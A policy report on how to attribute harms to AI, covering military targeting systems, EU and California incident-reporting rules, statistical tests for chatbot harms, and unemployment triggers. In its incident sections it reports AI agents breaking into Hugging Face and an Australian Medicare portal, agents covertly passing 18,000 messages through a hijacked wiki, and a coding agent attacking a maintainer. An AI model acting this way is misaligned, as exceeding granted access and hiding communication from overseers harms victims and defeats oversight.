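Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mechanism's renewal three times that autumn, and the mechanism closed in November. In June 2018, the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself, in a forum where no country has a veto. Its Investigation and Identification Team published its first findings, on attacks in March 2017, in April 2020. The team did not hold Syria responsible for the April 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, until January 2023.

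The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. Bashar al-Assad's government refused it access to the sites, so it relied on samples, munition fragments, satellite images and witnesses. Russia and the Assad government, which fell in December 2024, rejected its findings. The team could still reach conclusions without the suspect's cooperation, though this sometimes took years.

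### What an equivalent for AI would need

Investigators of AI weapons would have a harder question to answer than the OPCW team, which only has to show who used chemical weapons because they are illegal however many people they kill. Using AI to choose targets is generally legal, and chemical traces in a bomb crater can't show whether software recommended the target. To say that AI caused a death, investigators must also work out what would have happened without it.

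Investigators would have to rely on records, as they relied on samples in Syria. For each strike, a military could store the model version, the data the model received, its recommendation, the name of the person who approved the recommendation and how long that person took. Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence. If each strike record had kept that label, CENTCOM could have answered the question about al-Rawi.

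A military could change its logs after a scandal. To guard against this, it could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code computed from the files. The code reveals nothing about the files' contents, but any later change to them would produce a different code.

Investigators with access could then run an experiment that economists cannot. They could give ten teams of analysts the intelligence that CENTCOM had before the war, without Maven, and disguise the sites so that nobody recognised Minab. The teams should have a realistic time limit, because with unlimited time they might catch an error that CENTCOM's staff would have missed. If eight teams put the school on their target lists, Maven probably made little difference to that choice. If only one did, Maven probably mattered. The result would be a rough guide, because the analysts would not be under the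 pressure of a war's first day.

The main obstacle is getting access to the weapons' logs. Military systems mostly fall outside AI incident rules, so a civilian regulator would have no right to see them. A government might let security-cleared inspectors examine the logs if they could publish a conclusion without the evidence. Allies might accept such a conclusion from one another, but an enemy whose civilians had died would have little reason to believe it.

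### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In November 2026, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). The parties must now "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

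Even a binding treaty might not cover the cases with the most reported deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. A Kargu-2 working alone would fit that definition, but Maven and Lavender would not, because a person approves each target, even if the review is brief.

States could set up an investigative body without waiting for the treaty by going through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and has no veto. In December 2016, while the Security Council was deadlocked, the Assembly set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. The Assembly could do the same for strikes that involve AI, although it could not force a military to hand over its logs.

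## Do AI incident rules catch the harms that AI causes?

Unlike militaries, civilian AI developers are legally required to report some of the harm their systems cause. The European Union and California have written such rules, and a government could use the reports to measure harm for a policy trigger. Each report already includes a judgement about whether AI was responsible. But the rules were written for sudden, serious events, and many of the harms that people blame on AI are the sum of many small harms.

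### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad. It covers a patient's death from a wrong dose that hospital software recommended, even though a nurse gave the dose.

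Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report serious incidents to national authorities under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hinder a later study of the causes.

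The Act also sets a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. But an event is a serious incident only if AI led to the harm, so a company could try to delay the deadline by arguing that it wasn't aware of one until it accepted that its system was responsible.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has a start date of 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Steptoe notes that duties the regulation doesn't address keep their original dates. The reporting duty may therefore apply already, but it would cover few systems or none until December 2027.

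Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets the deadline in days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases.

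| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
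| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines by the huge amount of computing used to train them. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
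- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

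"Materially contribute" resembles the test that British judges applied to the steelworker's silica dust, and it is easier to meet than the but-for test. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase, but it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. Applying this exclusion means comparing what the model provided with what people could have learned without it. For example, a developer whose model explained how to make a poison could argue that a textbook explains it too.

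The words "single incident" may exclude even more harm. If AI agents acting on their own cheated 20,000 pensioners out of $100,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 20,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

A case from July 2026 shows how the two laws can differ. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents responsible were built on its own models, which it had been testing internally. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in the EU but that future ones may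 not be. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches.

### A stress test with ten incidents

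In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They based it on existing AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, then tried it on ten documented incidents. The procedure has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
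|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident can we be? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 on a five-level scale? |
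| 6. Spread | Do countries have to cooperate to contain it? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided harm reveal a flaw that others share? |

The procedure discards an incident at once if AI was not a cause or if existing rules exclude it. An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to "escalate", the most serious outcome. "Alert" means that governments should share information or offer support.

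| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to speed up espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents, Moltbook, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
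| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel reportedly used Lavender and another AI system, The Gospel, to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
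| A Russian-linked network of websites planted disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate |

The ricin plot failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and they already knew some toxicology. Gomez and colleagues wanted weapons cases to escalate before any harm occurred, as a single case of smallpox does under the International Health Regulations. But their rule for weapons cases comes third, after the question about causation, so the plot never reached it. This order is risky because evidence about AI use usually emerges last in a weapons investigation. An assessor could instead mark the case "unknown" and reopen it once the police have searched the suspects' devices.

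The military case failed for a different reason. The procedure has no exclusions of its own, but it follows those in existing law, and AI laws mostly exclude military systems. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI led to civilian deaths in Gaza.

In the school-shooting case, OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations. Gomez and colleagues treated AI's role as a missed chance to detect the danger, not as part of the causal chain. That seems right if the question is about AI, but the company's alleged silence might still have been a but-for cause of the deaths.

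Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the procedure would fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. The Grok case shows how much the result depends on judgement. Each image scored only 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues rated the millions of images together at 4 or 5, which was enough to escalate. They also say that the incident never scored above 3 in any single category of harm on a scale with numerical definitions.

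### Why the rules miss so much

Gomez and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in the EU and California rules, and found four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

Both laws mostly require confirmed harm, even when the danger comes earlier. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but will probably never see what they do with the copy. Gomez and colleagues say that SB 53 covers such a theft if it causes death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The definition for developers' reports omits property damage, so the gap is larger than they describe.

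The rules also assess incidents one at a time, so they can miss harm that accumulates, as it did with Grok. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, handles this better by making firms add together computer failures that have the same root cause.

Some thresholds are too vague or too high to be useful. A developer can't easily tell within days whether its chatbot has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds are clear, but a cyberattack that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm could fall far below them. DORA is again in between, with thresholds such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption or more than €100,000 in losses.

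Fourth, the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. They work badly for standing harms, which are ongoing, are spread over many people, and have no single event that marks their start.

### Standing harms and tolerance-based monitoring

Psychological harm from chatbots is the clearest example. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk signs for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In OpenAI's October 2025 post, however, the 0.07% covered only psychosis and mania, and a separate 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning. This harm has no particular start date from which to count a 15-day deadline. It also occurs everywhere at once, so a rule triggered whenever such harm crosses borders would be triggered permanently, and officials would soon ignore it.

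Banks have a similar problem because fraud never stops. They measure their usual losses and act when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. Developers would first agree on categories, because OpenAI's risk signs and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" overlap but differ. They would then monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and regulators would define what sudden or sustained rise requires a report. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that someone must decide what baseline is acceptable.

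Comparing current harm with a baseline would probably catch a new model that suddenly made things worse. It would miss a harm that was already serious when monitoring began and then stayed level, because the baseline would include it. To find that kind of harm, analysts need to estimate how many people would have become ill without the chatbot.

We cannot tell from OpenAI's count whether AI caused users' psychosis or mania. Any service used by 700 million people a week would have many users with these conditions, even if it caused none of the cases.

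### How vaccine regulators separate coincidence from cause

Medicine regulators face this problem whenever millions of people receive a new vaccine, because some of them will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence. Regulators use observed-versus-expected analysis, which compares the number of reported cases with the number expected by coincidence. They calculate the expected number by multiplying the number of people vaccinated by the usual rate of the illness and the length of the observation period. If an illness normally affects 10 people per million each year, about 0.4 cases should occur by coincidence among a million people in the two weeks after vaccination.

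In early 2021, doctors in several European countries reported blood clots in people who had just received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Denmark paused its use on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same four days later. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its first analysis on 18 March. It had received 469 reports of clots of all kinds, fewer than it would have expected without the vaccine. But it had also received 12 reports of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain among vaccinated people under 50, when it would have expected 1.35.

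The ratio is 12/1.35, or 8.9, so the attributable share is about 89%. The probability of 12 or more cases occurring by chance alone is less than one in ten million. The EMA still described the link as possible but unproven, because doctors might have been more alert to clots after vaccination and the background rate was uncertain. On 7 April it concluded that the unusual clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. By then most countries had resumed vaccinating, many of them only for older people. Denmark soon dropped the vaccine from its national programme. The countries that paused had done so before anyone had established whether the vaccine caused the clots.

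The effect was visible in the narrow category but not in the broad category of "blood clots". A count of "mental health problems" among chatbot users could hide a rare kind of delusion in the same way. The vaccine patients also had low platelet counts and unusual antibodies, which helped doctors recognise individual cases. Psychosis after months of talking to a chatbot has no known biological marker of that kind.

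### The same method applied to a chatbot

Suppose 10 million people in a country regularly use a chatbot, and hospitals record a first diagnosis of psychosis in 3,900 of them in one year. The expected number depends on which people the analyst compares the users with.

| Comparison group | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Expected cases | Excess | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30 | 3,000 | 900 | 23% |
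| Adults of the same ages | 36 | 3,600 | 300 | 8% |
| Adults of the same ages with similar earlier symptoms | 38 | 3,800 | 100 | 3% |

The first row is affected by selection bias. Chatbot users are younger than average in this example, and psychosis often begins in early adulthood. The illness also leads some people to use a chatbot, because they are already sleeping badly and feeling suspicious of their friends. The third row adjusts for this bias and shows an excess of 100. Chance would produce an excess at least that large about 5% of the time. The adjustment must use symptoms from before people started using the chatbot, because if the chatbot itself keeps people awake, adjusting for later insomnia would remove part of its effect.

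Reporting bias can raise or lower the estimate. The 3,900 includes only patients whose doctors recorded their chatbot use. If doctors missed a quarter of the users, the true number is 5,200. The excess over the expected 3,800 is then 1,400, or 27% of the 5,200.

Now suppose that newspapers report on the problem and doctors start asking more patients about chatbots. The next year, doctors identify 90% of the users instead of 75%. Recorded cases rise by 20%, from 3,900 to 4,680, although no more people have fallen ill. A tolerance set at a 15% rise would be exceeded because of the news coverage. If reporting had not changed, the tolerance would not have been exceeded, even though the chatbot was harming about 1,400 people every year.

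A developer could get better evidence by changing its product for a random half of its users, for example by ending very long conversations at night. If 2,400 people in that half became ill, compared with 2,600 in the other half, the change probably prevented about 200 cases. This would show whether one way of reducing the harm works, though it wouldn't measure the chatbot's total effect. The developer would need hospital data, which it doesn't have, and the hospitals don't have the conversations. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for a similar split, in which the developer can see the hazard but not the harm and has the least incentive to report.

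### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with access to better models that others had resold illegally. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

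Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At the spring rate, 16 days would have brought at most about 105 reports. The October rate was therefore at least 7.9 times the spring rate, and the excess makes up about 87% of the October reports.

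This is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that 87% of the breaches were due to AI. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports. If 500 of the 830 reports stemmed from one such break-in, the remaining 330 would still be about three times the spring rate, but there would be a much smaller rise to attribute to AI. A newly discovered flaw in popular software could also have made attacks easier, whether or not the attackers used AI. Nippon.com reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but an attacker who used AI might have succeeded without it.

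Criminals were already using AI in the spring, so a comparison with the spring measures the effect of whatever changed over the summer, which might include better models, cheaper access or more criminals learning to use AI. AI's total contribution could be larger.

Neither country's figures yet show what share of the rise is due to AI. The British statement has no count, so nobody can calculate a ratio from it, but its description of the attacks suggests how AI might have increased the total. If attacks took fewer resources, criminals may have attacked organisations that were not worth attacking before. AI would be a but-for cause of those attacks, even though the methods were old. If AI only let criminals attack the same targets sooner, the number of reports should fall back later.

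To narrow this down quickly, investigators could take a random sample of 100 of the Japanese breaches, count the separate attacks behind them, and look for signs of automation, such as dozens of different attempts within a few seconds. They could also check whether reports had risen for personal data lost in ways that AI hardly affects, such as misplaced papers. If so, organisations had probably become more willing to report. If those reports had stayed level while break-ins rose eightfold, a change in reporting would be a poor explanation for the rise.

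### Incidents that reach governments late

Sometimes AI's role is clear, but officials learn about the incident too late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

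Under a five-day deadline like the one in the EU's code, the government would have learned of the breach by early July if OpenAI had noticed it when it happened. But the EU's rules protect people in Europe, and SB 53 would probably not have applied, since no injuries or enormous losses followed. Reports under SB 53 also go to California, whose officials may pass them to other American authorities but have no duty to tell a foreign government.

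Reporting deadlines don't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI has since filed a report with the Commission, which won't say when it received the report. The code of practice sets no clear deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable harm.

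Journalists and volunteers fill some of these gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held 962 incidents in March 2025. Contributors work mainly from news stories, and a handful of contributors have each submitted hundreds of reports. An event qualifies if it involves alleged harm or near harm and an AI system is "implicated", a much weaker condition than causation. The database is useful for finding cases, but a trigger based on its monthly total would partly measure how active its editors were and how interested newspapers were in AI.

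Official counts also need a correction for delay. Suppose half of all incidents normally reach the government within a month. If the government has 20 reports about June by the end of July, the final number will probably be about 40. Epidemiologists make this kind of adjustment, called nowcasting, when hospitals are slow to report cases. It works as long as the delays stay roughly the same, but a handful of AI companies would supply most of the reports, and any one of them could lower the latest count by delaying its reports.

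## When must a response wait for proof that AI was the cause?

Findings about AI's role in a harm usually come months or years after the harm. Longer unemployment benefits can start without such a finding, because laid-off people need money whatever put them out of work. Rules that slow down the use of AI are harder to justify if AI turns out not to be the cause. Anthropic's June 2026 framework ties both policies to the same unemployment rate.

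### Anthropic's three tiers

| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people who have used them up, limits on how fast firms displace workers |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, possibly with levies on AI use to help pay for it |

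US unemployment reached 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020, each time for reasons unrelated to AI. Longer unemployment benefits would have made sense in all three recessions. So would Anthropic's proposed monthly payments, which would also go to people who have searched for a first job without success, such as graduates whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

Limits on displacement are different because the unemployment rate can trigger them without a finding about cause, but nobody can apply them without one. Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that slow the displacement of workers if disruption at this level exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. It wants them to apply to every firm, since a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. Suppose a furniture maker loses 30% of its orders in a banking crisis. A limit on all layoffs would force it to pay staff who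 have nothing to do, and it might go bankrupt. A limit only on replacing people with AI would avoid this, but an official would have to decide which of its layoffs were due to AI.

A 10% unemployment rate also doesn't show whether the jobs will come back. Anthropic wants temporary support for a temporary shock and permanent changes for a lasting one. It warns that some measures suited to a short shock could make a lasting one worse. It suggests that governments also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but doesn't explain how these indicators would move a country between tiers.

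The threshold for the top tier is vague. The highest monthly unemployment rate since modern records began in 1948 was 14.8%, in April 2020, but economists estimate that about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933. Unemployment could pass the 2020 peak and still be about ten points below the 1933 peak.

### The case for ignoring the cause

Some economists and campaigners would avoid having to prove AI was the cause by helping everyone who loses a job. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for ordinary unemployment insurance, partly because nobody knows whom AI will hurt. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A special subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need it.

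*AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the workers' advocacy group NELP, likewise argues that policymakers can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. Searchlight criticises OpenAI's safety-net proposal for offering help with "industry-specific displacement", which could bring back the narrow eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

These are good arguments for cash, but existing unemployment insurance would leave many people out. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites official figures from 2022 showing that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have been eligible did not apply. Most freelancers don't qualify, and Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay for at most 12 weeks. These gaps are reasons to broaden the programme, and a causal test would not close them.

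The cause matters more for other kinds of help. A call-centre worker laid off in a recession may get her job back when customers return, but one replaced by a chatbot probably needs to train for something else. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, therefore proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. This would require identifying those workers, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists the reliable attribution of layoffs to AI as an open question about the bills now before Congress.

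American law already has a causal test for some unemployed people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, Disaster Unemployment Assistance goes to workers who can't get regular benefits and whose unemployment is directly attributable to a declared major disaster. That test is fairly easy to apply after a hurricane, which has a date and a path, so a waiter can show that the storm closed his restaurant. It would be harder to apply to AI because its spread has no date or path.

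### Extended Benefits and the look-back test

A safety net with no causal test still needs a rule to switch it on and off. Insurers use the term basis risk for the chance that a parametric trigger fires when the intended harm hasn't happened, or doesn't fire when it has. The Extended Benefits programme has faced this risk for decades. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, by Bell, Hedin and colleagues, describes the programme's four triggers, three of which are optional for states.

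| Measure | Threshold | Look-back test | Extra benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of insured workers claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 weeks |
| Same share | 6% | None | 13 weeks |
| Unemployment rate, averaged over three months | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the previous two years | 13 weeks |
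| Same rate | 8% | Same as for 6.5% | 20 weeks |

Under the look-back test, unemployment must be rising as well as high. Suppose unemployment in a state goes from 5% to 10% and stays there. In the first year it is at 200% of its earlier level, so the extra benefits start. Two years later it is at 100% of its level in both previous years, so the benefits stop, although unemployment is still 10%.

This happened in California. The extra benefits began in March 2009, when unemployment was 9.7%, and ended in May 2012, when it was 10.9%. Congress had temporarily extended the look-back to three years, but California still failed the test, which required a rate of about 9.9% or less in one of those years. Nearly 100,000 people lost the benefits.

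A look-back test would be particularly unsuitable if AI reduced employment permanently, because after two or three years the trigger would treat the loss as normal.

During the pandemic, a different flaw ended the extra benefits in 33 states and territories. The trigger used the share of workers claiming regular benefits, which leaves out anyone who has moved on to an extension, so the measure fell as the programme took people on. In Minnesota, the official share fell to 4.80% in late 2020, just under the threshold, and the programme switched off. Bell and colleagues calculate that the share would have been 7.41% with people on extensions included. An AI trigger could have the same flaw if, for example, it counted only unemployed workers who had not yet entered an AI retraining scheme.

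Because the triggers work so badly, Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers based on the unemployment rate reach substantially more people who have run out of regular benefits than triggers based on claims. But the unemployment rate can also fall because people leave the workforce. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that this caused the latest fall and that the workforce has shrunk by a million in a year. If all of them had stayed and were looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6%. That is an upper limit, because many probably retired or left the country.

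The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* offers a partial remedy. Extra benefits would wind down only if unemployment fell and the share of people of prime working age with a job rose. A legislature could use the same two conditions for an AI trigger. This would reduce the risk of support ending too early, but it would sometimes mean paying benefits for longer than necessary.

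### The Sahm rule's signal in 2024

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a trigger that responds earlier because it depends on a small rise in unemployment rather than a high level. It subtracts the lowest three-month average of the unemployment rate in the past year from the current three-month average. A result of 0.5 percentage points or more usually means a recession has begun.

The Hamilton Project published her proposal to use this rule for automatic payments. When the rule was triggered, the government would pay individuals, regardless of income, a total of about 0.7% of GDP. In July 2024, the three-month average was 4.13% and the low was 3.60%, so the reading was 0.53. With GDP at about $29 trillion that year, the payments would have totaled around $200 billion.

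No recession followed. As of April 2026, the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained* (2026). Sahm doubted the signal on the day. She told Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, that new immigrants and people re-entering the labour force had probably distorted it, because both groups count as unemployed while they look for work. About 420,000 people had joined the labour force that month. She also called the slowdown in the labour market "really serious", so some of the money would have gone to people who needed it.

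The plan in Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* limits the damage from such a false alarm. It makes payments in later years only if unemployment has risen by at least 2 percentage points in total, so a false signal would have led to only one payment.

The payment could also rise gradually with the indicator. Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* objects to treating a reading of 0.49 as safe and 0.51 as a recession. It cites work by Michaillat and Saez, who use a similar indicator and treat the probability of recession as increasing between readings of 0.3 and 0.8 points. If a government paid nothing at 0.3, the full amount at 0.8 and a proportional amount in between, a reading of 0.53 would release a little under half. That would have reduced a $200 billion mistake to about $92 billion, but the government would also have paid out on smaller rises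 that the original rule ignores.

The rule isn't detecting any AI shock now. Its reading in mid-November 2026 was 0.00, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026). Employers blamed AI for nearly 21,000 job cuts that month.

### The pandemic bonds

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank wanted money that would reach poor countries quickly in the next outbreak. In 2017 it sold pandemic bonds to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. Otherwise they would get it back with interest, which donor governments paid.

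The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, with 20 or more deaths in each of at least two countries. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of the cases. Cases in eligible countries also had to be growing exponentially.

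The growth condition delayed the payout. On 9 April 2020, AIR Worldwide, the company that checked the conditions, ruled that growth had not been fast enough. When Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reported the ruling, more than 100,000 people had died worldwide. About a week later, 11 weeks after WHO had declared an international emergency, AIR found from newer data that all the conditions had been met.

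The bonds and related insurance contracts paid $195.84 million. On 27 April the World Bank's partners divided it among 64 countries, which received between $1 million and $15 million each, and the last of the money arrived by 30 September. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that the facility paid out more than the public money that had gone into it.

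Whether the payout was late depends on whether it is judged against the global outbreak or the outbreaks in the poorest countries. The Center for Global Development reports that the 12-week wait was criticized because the cost of containing an epidemic grows exponentially. The World Bank replies that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the trigger was met, or 0.62% of the global total. The true number was probably much higher, since reported cases depend on testing, but the money arrived before the worst of the pandemic in many of these countries.

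The bonds had paid nothing for an earlier epidemic. According to Artemis, a news site that covers this kind of insurance, an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed enough people by December 2018 for a 30% payout on $95 million of bonds, or $28.5 million, but the terms also required the disease to spread across a border, and it had not. A separate cash fund, which a committee could release at its discretion, gave $50 million for that outbreak in 2019. Discretion is slower and more political than a formula, but it can deal with cases the formula's designers did not foresee. The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they expired in July 2020.

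### Jamaica's hurricane bond

Jamaica has used a similar bond to insure against hurricanes. Its $150 million bond of 2024 divided the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for air pressure at the centre of a storm. Lower pressure means a stronger hurricane. If a storm crossed a box with its pressure at or below that box's threshold, Jamaica would receive some or all of the money.

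Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe* reports that the storm crossed two of the bond's boxes, where its pressure had to fall to about 950 and 940 millibars to trigger a payout. Its pressure instead rose from 959 to 965. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960, so a slightly different path might have triggered some payment. Jamaica received nothing from the bond, although the government had declared the whole island a disaster area. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) presents this as evidence that the bond was badly designed.

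Meenan disagreed, explaining in Artemis' *Jamaica's disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout* that the bond covers losses severe enough to be expected about once in 42 years. Beryl was the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, so storms like it come about once every five years. Jamaica also had access to enough other money, including a $207 million credit line that it apparently never used. On this view, the bond worked properly because it was meant for rarer, more severe losses than Beryl's.

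Meenan's argument is convincing, but few of the people who lost their roofs would have known that their government had insured only against a worse disaster. A jobs trigger set at 8.5% unemployment could cause the same misunderstanding. If politicians present it as protection against AI, and unemployment stays below 8.5% while graduates can't find work, voters will think it has failed.

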